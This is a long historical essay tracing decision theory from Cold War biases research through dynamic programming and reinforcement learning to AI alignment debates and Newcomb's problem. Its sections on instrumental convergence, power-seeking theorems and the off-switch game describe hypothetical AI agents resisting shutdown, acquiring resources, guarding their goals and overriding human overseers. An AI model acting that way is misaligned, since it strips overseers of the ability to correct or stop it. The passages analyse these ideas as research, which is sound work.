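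In 1969 Daniel Kahneman invited Amos Tversky, a fellow psychologist in Jerusalem, to speak at his seminar on applied psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled that they began talking about errors of judgment afterward, and that the conversation became a collaboration of more than thirteen years. They thought that people judge probabilities by heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes cause large and predictable errors. In the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much he resembles its typical member.

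*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment that tests this. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. The experimenters told half the subjects that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. For each sketch, subjects estimated the probability that it described an engineer.

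Suppose a sketch fits engineers twice as well as lawyers. In the group with 70 engineers, the odds that it describes an engineer should be 7/3 × 2, which gives a probability of 82 percent. In the group with 30, they should be 3/7 × 2, which gives 46 percent. Whatever the sketch, the first odds should be 5.44 times the second. But the two sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. One sketch described a man called Dick as able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which has no bearing on his profession. Subjects put the probability that he was an engineer at 50 percent in both conditions. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70 and 30 percent.

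Edwards's subjects had held on to their prior odds too firmly, while these subjects dropped them as soon as they read a description. Tversky and Kahneman also had a new explanation for some of Edwards's results. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one-third another, a sample of 4 red and 1 white gives odds of 8 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, and a sample of 12 red and 8 white gives 16 to 1. Most people find the first sample more convincing because 80 percent of its balls are red. They respond to the proportion and overlook the sample size, which would make them look conservative whenever a large sample is only moderately one-sided.

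### Who paid

According to a note at the end of the 1974 article, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supported the research through a contract with the Oregon Research Institute. The Office of Naval Research monitored the contract, and the Hebrew University gave additional support. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), a technical report with the same title, lists the contract at $87,201 for May to December 1973, with the psychologist Paul Slovic as principal investigator. Slovic had earlier worked on Edwards's Air Force project, which studied the same subject.

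Most of the experiments in the article had already appeared between 1971 and 1973, so the ARPA contract did not start the research. Military support continued through the Office of Naval Research, which paid for Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980) and *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), on the conjunction fallacy.

ARPA wanted decision aids that the Defense Department could use. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1976) surveyed the field for ARPA's Advanced Decision Technology Program in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. They recalled that an earlier review had found people to be good intuitive statisticians and declared that "man gambles well". Someone who had read nothing since that review, they wrote, would be startled by the change of opinion. They concluded that decision makers needed training and aids to avoid biases, and that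 analysts should stop accepting their clients' intuitive probabilities uncritically. They also noted that hardly anyone had studied how to train decision makers, and that methods for evaluating decision analysis were poorly developed.

### Yudkowsky on biases and extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky started from this research in his writing on global risk. In *Two draft papers*, he announced two chapters for a book on catastrophic risks, one on the dangers of AI and one on heuristics and biases. He observed in a 2006 draft of the second chapter that few people would choose to destroy the world, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction should therefore study how people make mistakes.

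The published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), relies heavily on the literature that the military had helped pay for. Yudkowsky cites a study in which Slovic and Barbara Combs counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors about how often each cause of death occurs correlated strongly, at 0.85 and 0.89, with how selectively the papers reported them. He also cites research on people who live on flood plains and expect no flood worse than the last one they remember. He expected people to underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, because nobody can remember an example.

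Another of his examples comes from the Cold War. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and it occurs because detail makes a story more believable.

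Yudkowsky also discussed how people think about the end of humanity. He wrote in the conclusion that he had "personally observed" harmful ways of thinking beyond the standard biases, and the blog post *Existential Risks* (2007) reprints part of that conclusion. The largest disasters in recorded history killed tens of millions of people, but Yudkowsky suggested that extinction seems to trigger "a different mode of thinking", so that people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. This may be true, but he supported it only with his own experience, whereas he could cite experiments for the standard biases.

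The biases found in these experiments can lead people to overestimate the danger of AI as well as underestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman warned that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous when someone vividly describes what could go wrong, and that disasters may be easy to imagine without being likely. A detailed story about how AI destroys humanity can trigger the conjunction fallacy as easily as one about an invasion of Poland. But Tversky and Kahneman also found that people underestimate the chance that a complex system will fail when any one of its many parts could cause the failure. Someone worried about AI can fairly cite this finding, but then has to show that the danger from AI has this structure.

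LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, made the study of biases a shared hobby, and the Center for Applied Rationality began teaching workshops in 2012. Without the military-funded research, their account of what goes wrong in human thinking would be very different. But Edwards did not trust people to combine evidence and gave that job to a machine, while the rationalists hoped to teach people to do it themselves.

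### Does training work?

The intelligence agencies' research organization, IARPA, paid for one of the best-known tests of this hope. In two experiments published in 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game about biases or watch an instructional video. The training covered six biases in all, including anchoring (giving too much weight to an initial number) and confirmation bias (looking only for evidence that supports one's view). The games reduced the biases by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19 percent at both points.

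Repeated testing might explain part of such a reduction. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), people did the same twelve experimental tasks twice, up to a month apart, and the effects were markedly smaller the second time without any training. But repetition cannot explain why the games reduced bias more than the videos did, because both groups took the tests equally often.

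It is harder to tell whether people use the training when nobody reminds them of it. In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave business students a case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without telling them it had to do with biases. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first impression. This is encouraging, but when Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they found only twelve adequate studies of whether training lasts or transfers, and only one of those examined transfer. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

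Forecasting tournaments come closer to real decisions. IARPA ran one from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and treaties. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened.

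The tournament scored forecasts by their squared error. In the simplest version, someone who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones in each of the four years. If the untrained average were 0.20, training would lower it to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is small, but it came from a randomized experiment on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. A later analysis of the tournament data by Ville Satopää, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague found that much of the improvement came from less random scatter in people's forecasts. Training designed to correct biases may therefore help partly by making people more consistent.

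The Center for Applied Rationality's own evidence is weaker. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, surveyed people shortly before its four-day workshop and about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Some of the changes, in standard deviations, were:

| What the survey measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
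| Satisfaction with work | 0.36 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| One reasoning problem | 0.19 (not significant) |

A change of 0.45 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 67th. Nearly all the gains were self-reported, and Keys acknowledged that the workshop may have taught participants which answers were desirable. He had no control group, which made it hard to rule out other causes. For instance, people might sign up when their lives are going badly and improve anyway. Tversky and Kahneman had described the same problem in flight instructors, who believed that shouting at pilots after unusually bad landings worked, when such landings are normally followed by better ones anyway. Keys checked for this by asking the Center's staff whether participants usually arrived at a high or a low point in their lives. They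 leaned slightly toward a high point, but this was an intuitive judgment of the kind the Center teaches people to distrust.

The study could not show whether the workshop reduced biases. To avoid the effects of repetition, Keys gave each bias question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterward. This left groups so small that he could not detect anchoring, framing effects or miscalibration even among people who had not yet attended. The remaining question was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 percent got it right and afterward 43 percent did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

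One survey question was whether people's emotions helped or hindered them "in pursuing [their] goals". Horkheimer would have recognized this as subjective reason, since the question treats feelings as means and does not evaluate the goals. The Center did care about ends, though the survey did not measure them. Keys described its long-term aim as a community that combines competence and clear thinking with "do-gooding".

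### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1980s that many so-called biases are sensible responses to the environments people live in. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the 70 and 30 percent matter only if someone drew the sketches at random. Subjects had only the experimenters' word for this, and in ordinary life people rarely describe someone they have picked at random. Subjects paid more attention to the proportions when Gigerenzer and his colleagues let them draw the sketches from an urn themselves.

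The same argument applies to Edwards's experiment. Suppose a cautious student suspects that half the colors the experimenter reports are meaningless, equally likely to be red or blue whichever bag he chose. She then gives a reported red chip a probability of 0.6 if the bag is mostly red and 0.4 if it is mostly blue, so each one multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by only 1.5. For her, a sample of eight red and four blue chips justifies 84 percent confidence that the bag is mostly red, instead of 97 percent. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a source she doesn't fully trust, even though her answer looks conservative.

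Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better with counts than with percentages. Suppose 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Many people think a woman with a positive result very probably has cancer. The answer is easier to see if we imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 also test positive, so only 8 of the 103 women with positive results, about 8 percent, have cancer. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that presenting problems as counts raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 percent. Yudkowsky used the mammogram problem in his online introduction to Bayes' theorem and cited their paper, so the rationalists learned from both sides of this dispute.

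Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had discovered the benefit of counts themselves, and that many biases remain when problems are stated in counts. One of their earlier problems supports the second point. It describes a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asks which records more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, with about 55 such days against 25, because small samples vary more. Only 21 of 95 students chose it, although the question was about counting days. A 2017 review found a smaller benefit from counts than Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had, with correct answers rising from about 4 percent to 24 percent.

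Gigerenzer's criticism is strongest when an experiment depends on an assumption that people had reason to doubt. It helps less with a unique event such as human extinction, because we can't imagine a thousand cases of it as we can with mammograms. He doubted that probability theory sets any standard for such events, whereas Edwards, Tversky, Kahneman and Yudkowsky followed Savage in thinking it does.

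### The axioms as the standard of error

This research seriously undermined Cold War rationality as a description of how people decide. Schelling's calculations about threats assume that a government will respond to a 15 percent risk of war in proportion to the size of the risk, which strategists could no longer take for granted after 1974. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people chose between programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program was described as leaving 400 people certain to die, only 22 percent chose it.

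But Tversky and Kahneman could call these answers errors only because they had a standard of correctness, which they took mostly from probability theory and the axioms. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, their later review for the Office of Naval Research, concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, but it left the prescriptive theory in place. Savage had defended his axioms by rearranging Allais's gambles and correcting his own choice. People who train themselves against bias do the same thing more systematically.

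Tversky and Kahneman thought the standard was incomplete. Someone who believes that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads can hold consistent probabilities and satisfy Savage's theory. She is still unreasonable if she also believes that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. They concluded that a rational person's probabilities must fit everything else she believes, and that no simple formal procedure can check this. This was a significant concession, because the Cold War rationalists had hoped for rules that anyone could apply without judgment.

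The axioms about preferences also proved harder to teach than the rules of probability. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave students Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, together with arguments for and against Savage's axiom. Many kept violating the axiom after reading the case for it. A student who hears why the small hospital has more unusual days will probably change her answer, because she has learned something about chance. But she may understand Savage's argument completely and still prefer to bet on the urn whose contents she knows.

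## How the utility-maximizing agent entered AI and alignment, 1953 to now

Slovic and Tversky could not persuade all their students to accept Savage's axiom, but someone who builds an artificial agent can choose its preferences and program it to maximize expected utility. AI researchers took much of the mathematics for building such agents from people who worked for RAND in the 1950s.

### Dynamic programming

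Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician, consulted at RAND in the summer of 1949. In his autobiography, excerpted in Stuart Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he recalled asking his colleague Ed Paxson what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decisions, in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. Bellman joined RAND full-time in 1952 to develop the subject, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*.

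Bellman also claimed that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Defense Secretary Charles Wilson, who hated the word "research". The story can't be quite right, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in a paper published in 1952.

A plan with twenty stages and ten options at each has 10²⁰ possible versions, far too many to compare. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that it is enough to have a policy, a rule that gives the right decision for each state, without working out the whole plan in advance. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it produced.

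One of Bellman's examples is a fragile machine that can dig in either of two gold mines. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of extracting 30 kilos from the first mine and a 95 percent chance of extracting 10 kilos from the second, and breaks for good if it fails. The first mine has the larger expected yield, 24 kilos against 9.5. But if the owner wants to dig once in each, she should start with the second, which gives 9.5 + 0.95 × 24 = 32.3 kilos on average, while the other order gives 24 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 31.6. Bellman recalled that the equation for this problem arose in "multi-strike analysis", which suggests that the machine first stood for a bomber and the mines for its targets.

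Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a RAND paper, considered a factory machine that wears out and asked when its owner should inspect or repair it. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action. The form now common in AI, which Littman uses in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), is:

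V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, which does not appear in Bellman's 1957 paper, is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and γ is 0.8:

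| State | Action | Earnings this week | State next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good or worn, equally likely |
| Worn | Run | 3 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −4 | Good |

The solution is 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. We can check this by putting the numbers back into the formula. A good machine is worth 10 + 0.8 × (½ × 30 + ½ × 20) = 30. Repairing a worn one is worth −4 + 0.8 × 30 = 20, while running it for another week is worth 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19, so the owner should repair it.

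We can find these values by starting with zeros and applying the formula repeatedly, a method called value iteration. After one round, which is the same as having one week left, the values are 10 and 3. With one or two weeks left, it is best to run the worn machine, and with three it is best to repair it. An owner with a discount factor γ of 0.5 would never repair it.

The formula takes the rewards as given, so Bellman defined the best policy by "some preassigned criterion". He also wrote that when chance affects the results "we must agree" to judge a policy by an average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can justify averaging if the numbers averaged are utilities. But the theorem does not show that the value of a whole history is the sum of its weekly rewards, which is a further assumption.

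Bellman knew how much the method assumed. When people asked him why mathematicians could not solve the problems of society, he answered that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

### From stochastic games to learning machines

Lloyd Shapley had already solved a more general problem in *Stochastic Games* (1953), where two players' choices together determine both their immediate payoffs and the next state. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game and with proving that a competitive game of this kind has a value when players discount the future. His proof extended von Neumann's minimax theorem to a series of linked games. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with a single player, as Neyman explains in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. Shapley's paper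 lists his affiliation as Princeton, but INFORMS counts him among RAND's full-time and associated staff. Bellman cited him in 1954.

Chris Watkins connected this work to machine learning. He tells the story in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*. At a conference in 1987, Richard Sutton gave him a 1983 paper by Sutton, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins was fascinated but could not see why the program worked. He found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, in his employer's library. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the planner knows every probability and reward. Watkins asked what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a process and had to discover the probabilities and rewards itself.

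His answer was Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it will eventually get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. Suppose it estimates that repairing the worn machine is worth 10. It tries a repair, pays 4 and ends up with a good machine, which it values at 30. This suggests a value of −4 + 0.8 × 30 = 20 for the repair. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new figure, the estimate rises to 11. With enough experience in every state, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the correct values, even though the agent never learns the probabilities.

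This line of descent is documented, because Q-learning uses Bellman's recursion as a premise. Reinforcement learning also has other sources. Sutton and Barto built their program without Bellman's theory, and Watkins came to it through an interest in how animals learn.

Littman then replaced the maximum in Q-learning with a minimax and tested the result on a simple soccer game on a grid of twenty squares. One ordinary Q-learning player, trained against random opponents, won 99.4 percent of its games against them but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. A minimax player facing its own such challenger still won 37.5 percent, because it had learned to randomize, as von Neumann recommended. Littman cited von Neumann and Morgenstern and used a textbook on game theory, so this link is documented too. He knew less about Shapley at the time. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games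 that people play"*, he recalls finding out later that stochastic games, which he had thought of as a generalization of Markov decision processes, had come before them.

### Simon's alternative

RAND also supported the main alternative to maximizing. Simon's RAND memorandum *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) grew out of discussions the previous summer with Norman Dalkey, a developer of the Delphi method, and others. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices work out the value and probability of every outcome. He suggested that they look for a good enough option instead.

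A man selling his house might decide to take the first offer above $15,000. He raises that threshold if acceptable offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon also tried the idea on chess. In a middle-game position, eight moves by each player give about 10²⁴ possible sequences, but he could analyze two such games with fewer than 100 lines of play by looking for a clearly winning position.

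Simon's rule also works for someone who cannot rank all the options. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness may have no common measure for them, and Simon thought maximizing failed in such cases. Under his rule, the person sets a minimum for each and takes a job that meets all three. When Simon published a revised version in 1955, he thanked the Office of Naval Research and the Ford Foundation as well as RAND, so some of the same institutions funded both work on optimizing and criticism of it.

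Simon met Allen Newell at RAND, and with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Their later General Problem Solver compared the present state with a goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Both programs searched for something that met the goal and stopped when they found it, rather than maximizing expected utility.

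Simon's approach avoids much of the calculation in Cold War rationality but is no less instrumental. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve good goals or bad ones. Horkheimer had earlier described reason in almost the same way, but as an accusation.

### The textbook agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made maximizing the standard in AI with *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's most widely used textbook. They defined a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. They organized the whole subject around such agents, including older work on search and logic. Their chapters on decisions present von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and then show how to solve Markov decision processes by value iteration. Students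 of AI therefore learned utility theory and Markov decision processes as parts of one subject, and the textbook clearly documents the agent's descent from both.

Russell and Norvig knew that perfect rationality takes too much computation, and discussed limited forms of it. In the fourth edition of their textbook (2020), they added a warning that the standard model assumes people can give a machine a complete and correct objective, which is usually impossible outside games and simple tasks.

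### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro asked what a very capable chess-playing robot would do if its only goal was to win. It would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot win while off, and to acquire more computers, since they would help it win. It would also have a reason to protect its utility function, since a robot with a different one would win fewer games. Omohundro argued that nearly any advanced system would have such drives unless its designers counteracted them. He used the expected utility theorem to predict that self-improving systems would become maximizers, so there is a documented link between decision theory and his argument about AI.

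The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His argument depends less on the axioms, because it needs only an agent that is good at finding means to its ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined intelligence as something like skill at "prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general". This definition is close to Horkheimer's subjective reason, but the connection is only a resemblance.

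Alexander Turner and colleagues used Bellman's framework to make part of the argument exact in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states if it stays on, and in a fourth if it lets someone switch it off. If we assign rewards to the four states at random, the best one is among the first three with probability 3/4, so most reward functions favor staying on. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for much larger processes. But the theorems cover optimal policies for a broad range of rewards, while developers do not choose rewards at random and training rarely produces an optimal policy.

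### Money pumps and what they leave open

A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent which does not maximize expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards. The simplest example is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A and pays a dollar to get C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again but $3 less, and its preferences will lead it to make the same trades again.

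Yudkowsky and others used such arguments as reasons to expect powerful AI systems to act like utility maximizers. An agent that wastes resources in this way is less capable, so people or the agent itself may correct the fault.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer if we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. But this robot has no use for money or computers. The agent in the money pump may likewise enjoy trading. To predict that an AI system will seek resources, we have to assume that its preferences are about the state of the world and not about its own actions. That assumption may be a good one, but the theorems do not imply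 it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that the theorems usually cited assume axioms such as completeness and do not prove that an agent who violates those axioms must choose a worse option when a better one is available.

Suppose someone has no preference between a job in the city and a job by the sea, whether the seaside job pays $60,000 or $61,000. She does prefer the seaside job at the higher salary to the same job at the lower one. She might trade the seaside job at $61,000 for the city job, then trade the city job for the seaside job at $60,000, and end up $1,000 poorer. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she follows this rule, nobody can exploit her preferences, even though they are still incomplete.

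John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent could often do better on average if it committed in advance to complete preferences. Their reply depends on its own assumptions about what the agent can foresee and commit to. Thornley's case resembles Simon's job seeker of 1953.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, because people often hold several values that can't be measured on a common scale. The paper adds that a useful AI system can have preferences limited to its task. Designers can therefore choose whether to build a system that ranks every possible state of the world.

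### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used expected utility to look for an answer to Omohundro's problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain about those preferences. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

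Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot leaves its off switch enabled.

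If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth only 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. The robot should still wait if e is below 6/13, about 46 percent. For a more confident robot, which gives its action a 95 percent chance of being good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it will override a person who errs more than about 10 percent of the time. A robot that is certain its action is good has no reason to wait.

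The result therefore depends on the robot being uncertain in the right way. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot with a mistaken model of people's preferences may lose its incentive to obey just when people most need the switch.

The link to earlier game theory is documented. The year before, the same four researchers had defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a two-player Markov game in which a robot and a person pursue the person's goals together and receive identical payoffs. Shapley and Littman had studied competitive games of this kind.

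### Where preference learning comes from

If people cannot write down an objective, a machine might infer one from their choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons. Developers later trained language models such as ChatGPT the same way, by having people compare written answers.

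The method assumes that each clip has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, people should choose A over B about 73 percent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent. The computer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn a high score.

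This formula's documented origins are in psychology and the statistics of paired comparisons, not in the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Christiano and colleagues credited it to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for analyzing comparisons such as taste tests. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same model in 1929 to rate chess players, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar one in 1927. The formula also has an indirect connection with Cold War decision theory, because Christiano and colleagues mentioned a more general rule by Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had written a well-known game theory textbook with Howard Raiffa.

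Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much a person wants something by the risks she would take to get it, whereas Bradley and Terry's scores depend on how reliably people choose one thing over another. If 99 percent of readers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the formula gives it a lead of 4.6 points, however little they care about spelling. A harder question about medical treatment might divide them 60 to 40, which gives a lead of only 0.4. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the expected score as if it were a utility.

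### Do language models have utilities?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or a change in the law, and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

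Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers, and in the largest, preference cycles like the one in the money pump fell below 1 percent of cases. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries and found that as models grew, a lottery's utility came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When they asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. There is thus a documented line of descent from the axioms of 1944 to the test, but not to the models, which nobody had designed to satisfy those axioms.

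In the most widely reported result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). When they allowed GPT-4o to answer that the options were equally good, it mostly did. They also found that small changes in a question's format could change the values a model appeared to express.

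This is a serious problem for the exchange rates, because a forced choice can turn a slight habit of wording into a large difference in value. It does less damage to the finding about consistency, which rests on many kinds of outcome. But consistent answers to a questionnaire may only show that a model has learned which outcomes people usually rank higher. The ranking would also have to guide what the model does over a long task to count as a utility function in the sense that worried Omohundro.

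Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied longer tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same problems many times and divided the models' errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt, as it would if a model were steadily pursuing the wrong goal, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more consistent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, and found that as model size increased, the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

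Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measure does not settle whether models have stable utilities, because an agent can want the same thing every time and still make random mistakes pursuing it. The models they tested date from 2025, and developers have since trained models for much longer tasks.

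## Nuclear threats, Newcomb's problem and decision theory for AI, 1960 to now

To maximize expected utility, an agent has to estimate how likely each outcome is if it performs a given act. The estimate is difficult when someone has already predicted the act and responded to it, as a government does when it judges whether an enemy would carry out a threat. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s. AI researchers joined the argument because people and other programs can copy a program, read it and predict what it will do.

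### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb was a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California. According to Martin Gardner's 1973 column in *Scientific American*, he thought of his problem in 1960 while puzzling over the Prisoner's Dilemma. He never published it (Philopedia, *Newcomb's Problem*). The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick then introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

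You see two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Someone who predicts such choices correctly 99 percent of the time has already prepared the opaque box. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

In evidential decision theory, you calculate the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act. If you take one box, it is probably full. In causal decision theory, you count only what the act would bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so the probability that the box is full is the same whatever you do. If that probability is one half, for example, the two calculations are:

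| | Take only the opaque box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Causal | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 |

The causal calculation favors taking both boxes by $1,000, however likely the box is to be full. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do usually leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that someone facing a full box still gives up $1,000 by taking only that box. Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

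### Two prisoners as two predictors

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that every Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. He concluded that Newcomb's problem is all too common, in reply to some philosophers who thought it too fanciful to matter.

Lewis first restated the prisoner's dilemma with money instead of prison terms. You and your partner are in separate rooms, and each of you can take $1,000 or leave it. You get $1 million if and only if your partner leaves his $1,000, and he gets $1 million if and only if you leave yours. If you both leave the money, you get $1 million each, and if you both take it, you get only $1,000 each. But whatever your partner does, you are $1,000 richer if you take your $1,000, so taking the money corresponds to defecting.

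He then changed Newcomb's problem until it matched. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all if the million depends on a process that could be used to predict your choice. One such process is putting a replica of you in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica may be imperfect, and the easiest one to find is another person in your position, such as your partner.

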